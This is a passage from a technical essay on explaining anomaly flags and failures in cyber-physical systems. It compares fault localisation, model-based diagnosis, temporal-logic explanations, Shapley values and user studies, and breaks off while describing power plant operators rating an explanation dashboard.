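Their main example is a control system for an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down. Each of the two elevators has two actuators, one of them a backup. Whenever the pilot's command rises above a threshold, the measured position must settle close to the command within a set time. The researchers made the position sensors of both left actuators fail, the inner one at 2 seconds and the outer one at 4. (Their description of the set-up has these the other way round, but the results clearly show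 this order.) CPSDebug then works as follows:

1. It runs the tests and records 361 internal variables. In the example, 149 runs satisfy the requirement and one violates it.
2. It drops variables that are almost copies of others, with a correlation above 0.99. This leaves 121.
3. It mines properties from the passing runs, block by block. A tool called Daikon tries out templates such as "x is never negative" or "x equals y" and keeps those that always hold and are unlikely to do so by chance. It found 96.
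4. It checks these properties on the failing run. Seventeen broke, involving 19 signals in 5 blocks.
5. It notes when each signal first took part in a violation, groups the signals by time, and marks their blocks on the diagram.

In the resulting sequence of snapshots, fourteen signals became suspicious at about 2 seconds, first in the inner sensor's block and then, 0.04 seconds later, in the controller. The other five followed at about 4 seconds, all in the outer sensor's block. The aircraft still met its requirement at 2 seconds because the system could cope with one failed sensor, so an engineer who watched only the output would have seen nothing wrong before the second failure.

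For the tank, the passing runs might yield the properties "the float switch is on whenever the level is above 60 cm" and "the level never exceeds 62 cm". In the failing run, the first breaks when the level passes 60 cm and the second when it passes 62 cm. The pump-stop rule does not break until 38 seconds after the pump finally stops, so the switch property breaks first.

The order suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. Mined properties can also reflect coincidences in the data. For example, one of the 96 properties is that the failure signals for the two left sensors are always equal, which was true in the passing runs. This property was violated when one sensor failed before the other, but it would have held if both had failed at the same moment.

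### Four injected faults

The researchers also reduced the pressure in two of the aircraft's three hydraulic circuits. In a second model, an automatic transmission with 51 variables, they changed one entry in a table describing the engine and, separately, one condition for switching between states. They counted a fault as found if the explanation included a variable at the output of the faulty block.

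| Model | Fault | Suspicious variables, Daikon only | Found? | Suspicious variables, with timing | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (426 variables) | two position sensors | 17 | yes | 32 | yes |
| Aircraft | two hydraulic circuits | 44 | yes | 59 | yes |
| Transmission (51 variables) | table entry | 4 | yes | 6 | yes |
| Transmission | switching condition | 1 | no | 3 | yes |

The miss in the last row came from a known weakness of the first version, which Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2019) presented in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models*. The altered condition changed when the transmission switched states but not which states it used, and Daikon's properties don't involve time. The 2021 version adds a tool that learns how long a component normally stays in each state. This caught the fault but also marked more variables as suspicious in every test.

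The fix is partial because the timing tool only handles variables with a fixed set of states, such as a gear. It would still miss a level that falls too slowly unless someone first defined states such as "above 55 cm" and "below 55 cm".

CPSDebug also explains one failing run at a time, so it can't use what several failures have in common. It starts only after the system breaks its requirement, so it misses any fault that a backup hides. The researchers tested it on four faults that they chose and injected by hand, which are too few to estimate how often it would find a real one.

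Some newer methods look at a system's inputs instead of its components. Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, search for small input changes that turn a failing test into a passing one. In their example, an engine exceeds its speed limit within 10 seconds, and their program proposes less throttle at the start, harder braking from second 17 and less throttle again from second 36. Only the first change could have prevented the violation. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) searches for causes using a formal definition of what counts as the cause of a particular event, and *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) extends this to account for the size of each change.

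### Which faults were responsible?

Model-based diagnosis starts from a description of how each component behaves when it works. *Challenges for Model-Based Diagnosis* (Pill and de Kleer, 2024) defines a diagnosis as a smallest set of components such that the description agrees with the observations once we stop assuming that those components work. The duality of sufficient and contrastive explanations comes from this theory, which Reiter developed.

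A diagnosis of this kind accounts for everything unusual, whether or not it matters. Pill and de Kleer give the example of a television with a black screen and a remote control with a faulty transistor. A standard diagnosis would include the transistor, but a repairer would ignore it because it can't cause the black screen.

*Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2026) defines which faults are relevant to the violation of a particular rule. In one example, a room has three lights on one switch, and the rule is "if the switch is on, lights 1 and 2 are on". Light 2 is on, but lights 1 and 3 are off. The standard diagnosis is that lights 1 and 3 are both broken, although light 3 has nothing to do with the rule.

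Their test removes some faults from the diagnosis and checks whether the rule would still be violated. Removing a fault can contradict what we saw, since a working light 3 would be on. The test may therefore also drop some observations. In their notation, a group of faults Δ′ is irrelevant in a diagnosis Δ if some part OBS′ of the observations meets two conditions:

- the model, OBS′ and exactly the faults in Δ without Δ′ are possible together
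- whenever they all hold, the rule is violated

If we drop the observation that light 3 is off, the rule is still violated, because light 2 is on, so the switch must be on, and light 1 is still broken. Light 3 is therefore irrelevant. If only light 3 were broken, lights 1 and 2 would work whenever the switch was on, so the rule couldn't be violated whichever observations we dropped. Light 1 is therefore the relevant diagnosis.

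Whether a fault is relevant depends on the situation. In a power system with three generators, the rule is that an electrical line called bus 1 must have power if generator 1 or 2 is on. Generator 1 is on and generator 2 is off, but bus 1 has no power. Each of these two generators has a circuit breaker that is stuck open. Only generator 1's breaker is relevant, because generator 2 has no power to deliver. If generator 2 had been running instead, its breaker would have been relevant.

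### Compiling the answers in advance

Bozzano and colleagues translate the definition into a decision diagram before the system starts, leaving placeholders for the observations. When a violation occurs, the program fills in the observed values and extracts the diagnoses from the diagram. One version lists the largest sets of faults that fit the observations and removes the irrelevant faults from each. A fully symbolic version encodes both steps in a single diagram and avoids the list, which can grow exponentially.

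The researchers tested both versions on power systems with three to five generators and on the wiring of three to twelve houses. Building the diagrams took up to 21 minutes, but each diagnosis then took at most 0.04 seconds, and the symbolic version was faster. The building times exclude the diagram of the system itself, which they prepared beforehand without a time limit.

Irrelevant faults appeared in 76% to 80% of the standard diagnoses for the generators and 24% to 65% of those for the houses. The program removed an average of 1.6 to 3.7 faults from each affected diagnosis. The faults were random, so the figures don't show how often irrelevant faults would appear in a diagnosis in a real plant.

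The method handles only a single state of the system, so it can't yet diagnose a violation of the pump-stop rule, which involves time. It also assumes that a system without faults always satisfies the rule, and that additional faults never undo a violation. The second assumption fails for a tank with an inlet valve stuck open, if a drain that was also stuck open would keep the level normal. The violation then depends partly on the drain working, but the method identifies only faults as causes.

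The first assumption matters if we want to diagnose a detector's flag instead of a rule violation. Suppose the sealed tank's float switch and heater have both failed. The heater fault is irrelevant to the flag because the abnormal level and pressure would be enough to raise it. The switch fault is relevant, since without it only the temperature would be abnormal, which isn't enough. This works because our model of the tank never produces a flag without a fault, but real detectors raise false alarms. If a flag is possible with no fault at all, the method can return the empty set as its only diagnosis, even when the switch is stuck.

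### When expectations and behaviour can't agree

Sometimes nothing is broken, and the observer doesn't know why the machine behaved as it did. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) treats an explanation as a set of assumptions that keeps expected and observed behaviour from matching.

In their main example, the control centre of a wind park orders a turbine into normal operation, but the turbine starts adjusting its blades. The centre's model of the turbine has only three states: shutdown, reduced speed and normal operation. The turbine's own model has more states and comes with assumptions that the centre doesn't know about:

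- W: the wind speed is above 100 metres per second
- B: the battery is above 10%
- R: if the wind speed is above 100, the turbine adjusts its blades
- L: if the battery is low, the turbine reduces its speed

A solver checks whether both models can end in the same state after a given number of steps. Here they can't, because the order requires normal operation, while W and R together require blade adjustment. The solver returns a set of conflicting statements. The program removes the turbine assumption with the highest weight from that set and runs the check again, repeating both steps until the models can end in the same state. In this case it removes W, so the explanation for the control centre is that the wind is too strong. The explanation does not involve B or L.

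Removing R would also have restored agreement. The solver has no reason to prefer either, but R is a safety rule, and an operator who read it as the obstacle might try to switch it off. The weights decide which explanation the operator gets. (The paper lists R but not W in the conflicting set, although R conflicts with the order only if the wind is strong.)

Removing one assumption at a time can also produce an explanation that is longer than necessary. Suppose Q conflicts with both P and S. Removing Q resolves both conflicts, but a program that removes P first still has to remove Q or S. Alkhiyami and colleagues acknowledge that there may be several minimal explanations and that their program returns only one.

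Solving took 0.22 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states and 7 steps, and 72 seconds for one with 31 states and 28 steps. The researchers consider solving in real time infeasible and suggest storing explanations for expected problems in advance.

### What each method needs, and what a wrong model does

| Method | What engineers must supply | What they get back |
|---|---|---|
| Pham | measurements labelled internal or external, and the time of the failure | a ranking of components |
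| Steude and colleagues | normal recordings and a map of how disturbances spread | one or more likely sources |
| CPSDebug | a simulation with recordable internal signals, passing tests and an STL requirement | suspicious signals, by time and block |
| Bozzano and colleagues | a logical model of the components and their faults, and a rule | the sets of faults relevant to the violation |
| Alkhiyami and colleagues | two models of the machine and a list of assumptions | the assumptions that prevent agreement |

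For an existing plant, a map or a set of labels is the most realistic starting point. A complete logical model takes far more work, and Pill and de Kleer list obtaining such models as one of the field's open challenges.

Another limitation they list is that every model is an approximation. CPSDebug learns its model from passing tests, so if none of them covers a cold start, a normal cold start will look suspicious. Steude and colleagues built their map of the water plant from its documentation and couldn't fully check it, so some of the three misses may come from arrows missing from the map.

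Hand-written models often omit how one fault causes another. In an example by Pill and de Kleer, a short circuit in an amplifier's output stage overloads the stage before it until a transistor there burns out. The diagnosis correctly identifies the burnt-out stage but not the short circuit, so the replacement transistor soon burns out too.

If the model omits a component, a proof can identify the wrong part as faulty. Suppose the tank's model connects the float switch directly to the pump and leaves out the relay between them. The switch sends its stop signal at 60 cm, but the relay sticks and the pump keeps running. In the model, only a pump fault fits these observations, so the solver proves that the pump is broken and an engineer replaces a healthy pump. If the model included no fault that keeps a pump running after a stop signal, no diagnosis would fit, and the engineer would at least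 learn that the model was wrong.

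## Does the explanation describe the detector?

A solver proves sufficient and contrastive explanations about the detector itself, so they don't need a model of the plant. Temporal-logic formulas fitted to recordings come with no such proof, even when they match all the detector's decisions.

### Right about every recording, wrong about the detector

In the tank's five normal recordings, the level peaked at 62 cm or less and fell below 55 cm within 29 seconds. In the flagged one, it peaked at 80 cm and took 47 seconds. Suppose the detector uses only the peak and flags anything above 70 cm. The formula "the level falls below 55 cm within 38 seconds after the pump stops" matches its decisions on all six recordings. Two new recordings show that the detector doesn't work that way:

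| New recording | Peak | Draining time | Formula | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clogged drain | 61 cm | 50 s | violated | no flag |
| Fast drain | 75 cm | 33 s | satisfied | flag |

An engineer who took the formula as the reason for the flag would expect the detector to catch clogged drains, but it can't. More recordings help only if some are like these two. If high peaks and slow draining always occur together in the plant, the formula will fit a thousand recordings as well as it fits six.

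Labeling the recordings with the detector's own flags is a partial remedy, because it makes the formula a surrogate, fitted to imitate the detector. The example already used these labels, and they weren't enough.

Another check is to measure the surrogate's fidelity, the share of new recordings on which it gives the same answer as the detector. A poor surrogate can score well because flags are rare. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000 new recordings, a formula that every recording satisfies flags nothing but still agrees with the detector 99% of the time. A formula that catches five of the ten flags, with no false alarms, agrees 99.5% of the time and leaves half the flags unexplained. It is better to measure agreement separately on flagged and unflagged recordings. Even then, the result applies only to recordings like those in the test.

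The most direct check is to run the detector on synthetic recordings designed to test the explanation. Either row of the table would have been enough to refute the formula.

### Temporal anchors

Chiu, Le Ny and David (2024), in *Temporal Logic Explanations for Dynamic Decision Systems*, build the search for a formula around such queries. Their method treats the detector as a black box and needs only its answers. Given one recording and the detector's answer for it, the program looks for an STL formula that is true of the recording and reliably leads to the same answer. Two numbers measure how good a formula is:

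- precision: the share of random recordings satisfying the formula that get the same answer
- coverage: the share of all random recordings that satisfy the formula

A formula is an anchor if its precision is above a chosen threshold, such as 99%, and the best anchor is the one with the highest coverage. High precision makes the formula nearly sufficient for the answer, and high coverage brings it closer to being necessary.

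The code published with the paper, cipherlab-poly's *Anchors-signals-MCTS*, includes a thermostat as an example. It measures the temperature twice and switches off if either reading is above 20 °C. For the readings 19 and 21 °C, it switches off, and the program has to find out why. To see how precision and coverage pull against each other, suppose each random reading is equally likely to be anywhere from 18 to 22 °C:

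| Formula | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no condition | 75% | 100% |
| at least one reading above 19 °C | 80% | 94% |
| at least one reading above 20 °C | 100% | 75% |
| second reading above 20 °C | 100% | 50% |

The last two both pass a threshold of 99%, and the third row wins because it covers more.

In practice, the program can't list every formula, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing software. It starts with no condition. In each trial run, or roll-out, it picks a promising formula, extends it, samples random recordings that satisfy the extended formula, and uses the detector's outputs to update its estimates. After a set number of roll-outs, it chooses the best extension and continues from there. For the thermostat, the program found "at least one reading above 20 °C" with 15 roll-outs. This is exactly how the thermostat works, and every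 sampled recording was consistent with it.

*Explainability and reliability for automated dynamic decision systems* (Chiu, 2022) also applies the method to a simulated automatic transmission and to ACAS Xu, a neural-network collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The transmission study includes five monitors that are useful tests because they are themselves STL formulas, so the correct explanation is known. Chiu also uses the method to explain why the transmission engaged third gear while the car was overtaking, and why ACAS Xu changed its advice from a strong right turn to a weak one. These case studies cover individual decisions and are too few to estimate how often the method's formulas would be right.

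The guarantee is statistical, so even if 300 random recordings that satisfy a formula all get the same answer, the true share of exceptions could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. Queries can also expose a wrong formula only if the simulator produces a recording on which the formula and the detector differ. If the thermostat's simulator never produced a temperature between 19 and 20 °C, "at least one reading above 19 °C" would also have had a precision of 100%, and no number of queries could have separated the two formulas.

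Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, reports that the feature sets returned by sampling methods such as the original Anchors, which works on single readings, are in the vast majority of cases not sufficient for the answer. That fits the earlier checks on images, where most Anchors explanations weren't sufficient. An anchor with 99% precision allows exceptions by definition, so finding some doesn't refute it, but a user who reads it as a guarantee will be wrong quite often.

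### Which cases can occur?

A proof that holds "for every x" depends on which cases x the solver may consider. So far the tank's three readings could vary independently. In the sealed tank, however, rising water compresses the air, and the pressure roughly follows

pressure = 3 + (level − 50)/30

An engineer can give the solver this equation as a constraint. A level that is d cm away from 50 then contributes d/10 to the score directly and d/15 through the pressure, or d/6 in total:

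score = |level − 50|/6 + |temperature − 20|/5

At 80 cm the first term is 5, which exceeds the threshold of 4.5 by itself. Fixing either the level or the pressure also fixes the other, so the sufficient explanations are now {level} and {pressure}. The only contrastive explanation is {level, pressure}, so the temperature no longer appears in either kind of explanation. The temperature still contributes 2, so the first term must fall to 2.5 or less to clear the flag. This requires a level from 35 to 65 cm and the matching pressure, from 2.5 to 3.5 bar.

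If the readings are treated as independent, draining the tank to 60 cm leaves the score at 5 and the flag in place. With the equation included, the same change also lowers the pressure to about 3.3 bar, so the score drops to 3.7 and the flag clears. An engineer who drained the tank would see the second result.

But the equation describes the tank, not its sensors. With the equation as a constraint, no contrastive explanation consists of the level alone, yet an intruder can still clear the flag by faking only the level reading. A stuck gauge that shows 3 bar at 80 cm violates the equation. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) defines explanations only for cases that satisfy the constraints, so it gives none for this case. That is a serious limitation for anomaly detection, because detectors are often meant to find broken relationships between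 readings. I would give the solver only constraints that a faulty plant also has to obey, or run it both with and without the constraints.

Constraints can also weaken the link between an explanation and the detector. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with two yes-or-no features, where the classifier uses only the first. A constraint requires the first feature to be 0 whenever the second is 0, so knowing that the second is 0 is enough to guarantee the classifier's answer. The second feature therefore counts as a sufficient explanation, even though the classifier never uses it. Similarly, if the tank's detector used only the level, a solver with the equation would still prove that a pressure of 4 bar was enough for the flag. The proof would be correct, but it would rely on the tank's equation as well as the detector.

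There can be many such superfluous explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only the last of 21 features, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are 1. If all 21 features are 1, knowing any ten of those twenty guarantees the classifier's output. This gives 184,756 superfluous explanations in addition to the one that describes the classifier.

Cooper and Amgoud remove them by comparing coverage, which here means the set of possible cases an explanation applies to. They drop an explanation if another one applies to all the same cases and more. This leaves only the last of the 21 features. Comparing coverage doesn't help with the sealed tank, where {level} and {pressure} apply to the same cases.

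The comparison takes a lot of computation. Without constraints, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. Finding one explanation takes a manageable number of these checks, as in the deletion algorithm. To compare coverage, a program also has to rule out every explanation with better coverage, and testing each one means considering all the possible cases again. Cooper and Amgoud show that this makes finding an explanation much harder. They suggest using only a sample of the possible cases, such as a dataset. This greatly reduces the worst-case computation, but the explanations of different cases may no longer be coherent with one another.

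### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP also describes the detector when it breaks the correlations between readings, but researchers dispute whether it describes the right thing. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient explanation and irrelevant if it appears in none. They argue that a measure of importance should be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones, and that Shapley values can do the opposite, as they did in the earlier example with two inputs.

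An example in Marques-Silva's paper has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if the first two inputs are both 1 or if the full input is 0111 or 1010, and 0 otherwise. The input 0011 gives 0, and this output has two sufficient explanations, one using the values of the first and second inputs and the other using the values of the second and fourth.

| Input | In a sufficient explanation? | Shapley value |
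|---|---|---|
| First | yes | −0.125 |
| Second | yes | −0.333 |
| Third | no | 0.083 |
| Fourth | yes | 0 |

The third input gets some credit because revealing it can change the average output while other inputs are hidden. The average over all 16 cases is 0.375, and revealing that the third input is 1 raises it to 0.5. Revealing only the fourth input leaves the average at 0.375, and the changes it makes in other orders cancel out. These are exact Shapley values, so more accurate software wouldn't remove the problem.

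*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the argument to classifiers with more than two classes and features with more than two values. It also proves that an adversarial example that changes no more features than necessary never changes an irrelevant feature. This follows from duality, because the changed features form a contrastive explanation.

In one of their examples, the output is class 1 whenever the first of three inputs is 1, so the other two are then irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values are −0.04 for the first input and −0.17 and −0.29 for the others. This example is less convincing than the one with four inputs, because the calculation averages the class numbers 0 to 3, and renumbering the classes would change the result.

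Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two methods measure different things, so a disagreement between them refutes neither. They answer that a feature that can't help to keep or change the prediction is unimportant by any sensible standard. That seems right for explaining why there was a flag, but it is less clear for the score. In the sealed tank, the level and pressure raise the flag without the temperature, so the temperature is irrelevant to the flag, yet it contributed 2 of the 7 points. SHAP would report this contribution, and an engineer with a stuck heater would want to know about it.

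### Testing explanations by experiment

Where a solver is too slow, researchers can still test faithfulness by changing the readings an explanation names and seeing how the score changes. Diop (2026) does this in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* for a new detector called WAND. WAND combines the readings in many ways, each with its own weights, and gives a high score to cases that stand out in some of these combinations. A case's witnesses are the combinations in which it stands out, and the readings with large weights in them form the explanation.

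Diop ran two tests. In the first, he altered 3 or 6 features in synthetic data with 50 to 200 features, and measured the chance that an explanation ranked an altered feature above an unaltered one. Some anomalies shifted individual features, while others broke a correlation but kept each feature close to normal.

The second test used 33 real datasets. It replaced the features of a flagged case with their medians, starting with the most important, and recorded how quickly the score fell. It then started from the medians and restored the features in the same order. Faithfulness is the area under the score curve for restoring features minus the area under the curve for replacing them, so it lies between −1 and 1.

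| Explanation | Detector | Shifted features | Broken correlation | Faithfulness | Extra queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | WAND | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0 |
| SHAP | WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 | 9,745 |
| LIME | WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 | 600 |
| Built-in | ECOD | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 | 0 |
| Built-in | isolation forest | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 | 0 |

The first two columns of results are weak evidence of faithfulness. An explanation can identify the altered features by comparing the case with normal data, without using the detector at all. A faithful explanation would also score badly if the detector used the wrong features. Broken correlations were hard for every method (guessing scores 0.5).

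The faithfulness column does concern the detector, but its values aren't comparable across detectors. For the tank with independent readings, the correct order is level, pressure, temperature, and removing the readings in that order lowers the score from 7 to 4, then 2, then 0. Faithfulness is only about 0.1 in this case because the three contributions are nearly equal. ECOD, a detector that scores each feature separately, may likewise have a low figure because its scores are spread over many features.

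Comparing the witnesses with SHAP and LIME is fairer, because they all explain the same detector. WAND's better built-in method did at least as well as SHAP on 29 of the 33 datasets. The test may still favour WAND somewhat, because WAND's explanations weight each feature by its distance from the median, and the test replaces feature values with that same median. Replacing features one at a time can also create cases that never occur, such as a sealed tank at 50 cm and 4 bar.

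### Old explanations for a retrained detector

Plants and customers change, and engineers retrain detectors. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examines how such changes affect explanations, using card-fraud data with 376 features. Ozechi trained an isolation forest on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods. The distributions of more than half the features shifted, but he detected no change in how the features related to fraud. He used a method called ExIFFI to rank the features by their role in the forest's trees, then replaced the top five with their medians and measured the change in the score.

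For the original forest, that change shrank from 3.49% of the score in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative fall of 9%. For four forests trained on later periods, the relative fall was 4% to 11%. Ozechi also tested the original forest's explanations on forests retrained with newer data. The old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of five random features. The gap between old and fresh explanations didn't widen over time.

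So old explanations remained useful, but fresh ones were better. For an analyst, it matters more that all these effects were small. The five most important features held just 18% of the total importance, so replacing them changed the score by only about 3%, and a list of five reasons leaves out most of what produced the score.

Ozechi concludes that fidelity needs to be monitored separately because measures of detection performance don't reveal when it drops. In this study, though, fidelity and detection performance fell together, with the original forest's F1 dropping from 0.27 to 0.20. The study also covers only one dataset and one type of detector.

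A proof, by contrast, remains true of the version of the detector it was written for, but it may not hold after retraining. Suppose retraining raises the tank's threshold from 4.5 to 5.5. With independent readings, {level, pressure} guarantees a score of only 5, so neither it nor any other pair now guarantees the flag. The only sufficient explanation is all three readings.

### A faithful explanation of a poor detector

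An explanation can be faithful to the detector and still mislead, because the detector may be wrong about what is normal. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* shows how a detector can make this mistake. A linear autoencoder, whose neurons only compute weighted sums, learns a flat surface that runs through the training data. The paper proves that it reconstructs every point on that surface without error, however far the point is from any normal case.

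Suppose such an autoencoder learns from a healthy sealed tank with levels between 45 and 55 cm. Its surface is the line on which pressure = 3 + (level − 50)/30. A tank at 110 cm and 5 bar lies on the same line, so its reconstruction error is zero and the detector does not flag it. The detector does flag a tank at 80 cm with a gauge stuck at 3 bar, because that reading lies off the line. One contrastive explanation for that flag is {pressure}, since a reading of 4 bar would clear it. This explanation is true of the detector, but an engineer who replaces the gauge and sees the flag disappear may not notice that the tank still holds 30 cm too much water.

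Networks with ReLU neurons can fail in the same way. Beyond the edge of the training data, the neurons may stop switching on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one. In one experiment, the researchers trained an autoencoder on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched for images that it reconstructed well. They found a shape that isn't any of these digits, whose reconstruction error was 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47, so the detector would rate the shape as more normal than every training image.

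The failure didn't occur in every run. It depended on the digits and the random starting values, and sometimes it disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. Good results on known anomalies therefore don't rule it out. A method that explains only flagged inputs won't reveal it either, because the detector never flags the anomalies it misses.

The researchers recommend searching for such blind spots before using an autoencoder. A solver suits this task well if the network is small enough. An engineer could ask it for a case with a level above 100 cm and an error below the threshold, and it would either return one or prove that none exists.

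### Temporal logic inside the detector

Another way to connect formulas with decisions is to build the formulas into the detector. *ECATS* (Ferfoglia, Saveri and colleagues, 2024) starts with a fixed collection of STL formulas, called concepts. A neural network learns how much attention to pay to each concept for a given recording, then classifies the recording as normal or anomalous. The explanation consists of the concepts that received the most attention.

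ECATS averaged 96.5% accuracy on 200 simulated recordings of a train's cruise control, half of them anomalous. Seven of the recordings are outliers, which could account for most of the errors. Apart from these outliers, a clear-cut condition separated the normal recordings from the anomalous ones, and a plant would rarely have so many labelled anomalies.

However, the printed formulas differ slightly from the ones in the network. For one anomalous recording, the most important concept was that the signal stays at or below 37.3 from step 0 to step 24. This is true of every recording in the dataset. The concept was still useful because the network can use the margin by which a recording satisfies a formula, as well as whether it does, and the margins differed between normal and anomalous recordings. To make the explanation readable, the program lowered the limit to 28.7 and negated the formula,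 making it true of the anomalous recording and false of normal ones.

For this formula the change is fairly harmless, since lowering the limit reduces every recording's margin by the same 8.6. But 28.7 comes from the data. An engineer would have no evidence for reading it as the point at which the network changes its answer, because the network combines many concepts and may change its answer elsewhere.

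*Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) presents STELLE, a method for recordings with many variables and classes. Its explanations move further from the network. To explain a single recording, STELLE traces the network's answer back to the concepts that contributed most, then adjusts their thresholds, negates some of them and removes parts that make no difference. To explain a whole class, it builds a formula from the training recordings and their true labels. The researchers chose true labels so that the formula would describe the class without the model's biases. That is a reasonable aim, but anyone checking the detector needs to see those biases.

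Their main measure of quality, separability, also uses the true classes. It measures how well a formula distinguishes one class from the others, so a formula could score highly while disagreeing with the network on every recording the network gets wrong. Building temporal logic into a detector therefore doesn't remove the need to measure fidelity on new recordings.

The only way to avoid the problem entirely is to let the formula make the decision, as the learned monitors for hard drives and jet engines do. Their explanations are always faithful because the engineer reads the same formula that raises the alarm. But such a detector can catch only what its formulas can express, and simple thresholds missed most of the anomalies in the voltage regulators.

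## Do these explanations help the people who receive the flags?

An engineer who can read the exact formula behind an alarm still has to decide whether to dismiss it as false. If the alarm is real, someone has to find the fault early enough to act, for example before a tank overflows. An explanation helps if people do these things better with it than without it.

Schwammberger's *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* distinguishes correct explanations from good ones. An explanation is correct if it follows from correct models of the system and its surroundings, which a program can prove. It is good if it also measurably helps a particular group of people understand what happened, which only tests with those people can show. Researchers who developed solvers, formula miners and diagnosis programs have mostly tested whether the explanations these tools produce are correct, short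 and quick to compute.

### What would count as help?

According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people do a task, whether they know when to trust the model, and how much they say they understand and trust it. Self-reports are the weakest evidence. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that users will be more satisfied with nearly any explanation that isn't obviously false than with none. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) points out that people may also prefer less effective explanations.

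Overall accuracy can mislead here, as it can for surrogates. If only 20 of 100 flags are real faults, an engineer who dismisses them all is right 80% of the time. A useful study would report accuracy separately for real faults and false alarms, along with how long people took. It would also check whether people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. An explanation that makes every flag more convincing would fail this check, even if it described the detector perfectly.

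*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes user studies in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but explanations didn't significantly improve their performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Studies of flag explanations should therefore compare them with the bare anomaly score.

The most direct evidence comes from testing explanations with experts doing their real work. Researchers can also give lay people simplified tasks, or use a numerical measure instead of people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes all three approaches and notes that researchers use human evaluation too little.

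### Rules for what should have happened

Feng (2023), in *PARs*, did ask people who work with flags. The method explains a flag with a predicate-based association rule, which has up to four conditions and one consequence that normally follows from them. The main example is also a water tank:

level > 10 and pump on → valve open

The flagged case has a level of 11.1, with the pump on and the valve closed, so it violates the rule. An engineer learns which part is suspect and what state it should be in. The rule makes physical sense, because a full tank could burst if water keeps flowing in while the outlet is closed.

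A program learns such rules from the training data before any flag occurs:

1. It divides each numeric reading into ranges. Decision trees that predict one reading from the others supply the cut-offs, so the ranges tend to be informative about other readings.
2. It finds combinations of conditions that occur together in more than 1% of cases, or in more than ten cases if the dataset is small.
3. It turns these combinations into rules and keeps a rule if the consequence holds in more than 90% of the cases that meet the conditions.
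4. When a detector raises a flag, the program looks up the violated rules that have the fewest exceptions and cover the most data.

Looking up five rules took an average of 0.22 seconds per flag, compared with 26 seconds for Anchors. The rules describe the data and would be the same whichever detector raised the flag. Feng chose this approach, reasoning that users mainly need help with diagnosis and deciding what to do next.

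The arrow in a rule such as "level > 10 and pump on → valve open" can suggest more of a diagnosis than the data support. If the rule has no exceptions, it means that a high level, a running pump and a closed valve never occur together. "Level > 10 and valve closed → pump off" means the same thing but points to a fault in the pump instead of the valve. Which version ranks higher depends on how often each normal combination occurs in the data. The valve may be working properly if, for example, a stuck float switch has kept the pump running.

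For the user study, Feng recruited 30 people who regularly use anomaly detection for predictive maintenance, process monitoring or network security. They saw one table with several forms of explanation for the flagged tank, and ranked the forms by usefulness, assuming all the explanations were accurate.

| Form of explanation | Example | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Association rule | if the level is above 10 and the pump is on, the valve should be open | 1.4 |
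| Anchors | if the level is above 10, the pump is on and the valve is closed, the case is an anomaly | 2.3 |
| LIME | weights for conditions such as "level above 10" | 3.8 |
| SHAP | weights for readings, with their direction | 4.1 |
| COIN | weights for readings | 4.1 |
| SOAM | a list of abnormal readings | 5.3 |

Twenty-four of the 30 participants ranked the association rule first, mainly because they found rules easier to understand and because this one pointed to a specific suspected cause. The study measured participants' preferences without asking them to dismiss a flag or find a fault, and its only example was one in which the rule matched a physical law.

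The assumption that the explanations are accurate also matters. In a separate test, Feng altered one to three readings in normal cases and checked whether the explanations identified them. Given as many guesses as there were altered readings, the rules identified 66% of them on average, compared with 59% for SHAP. An engineer would therefore often be shown the wrong reading, and the study didn't test whether people would notice the error.

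The program found a violated rule more often for real anomalies than for false alarms, so finding none is weak evidence that a flag is false. This could help people dismiss flags, but the participants didn't test it either.

### Five operators at a power plant

Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, went to people who run a real plant. A team of four or five operators monitors a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg power station in Germany around the clock. The researchers trained an autoencoder on recordings from the unit and built a dashboard that explains its anomaly scores in several ways:

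- similar anomalies from the past
- a chart of how much each sensor contributed to the reconstruction error
- the actual curve of a sensor next to the autoencoder's reconstruction, which stands for the normal curve
- the alarms that occurred at the same time

In September 2023, they presented the dashboard to a group of operators on a training day and then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five included control-room operators and field operators, who go out to inspect and repair equipment. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. The five operators rated each part of the dashboard from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

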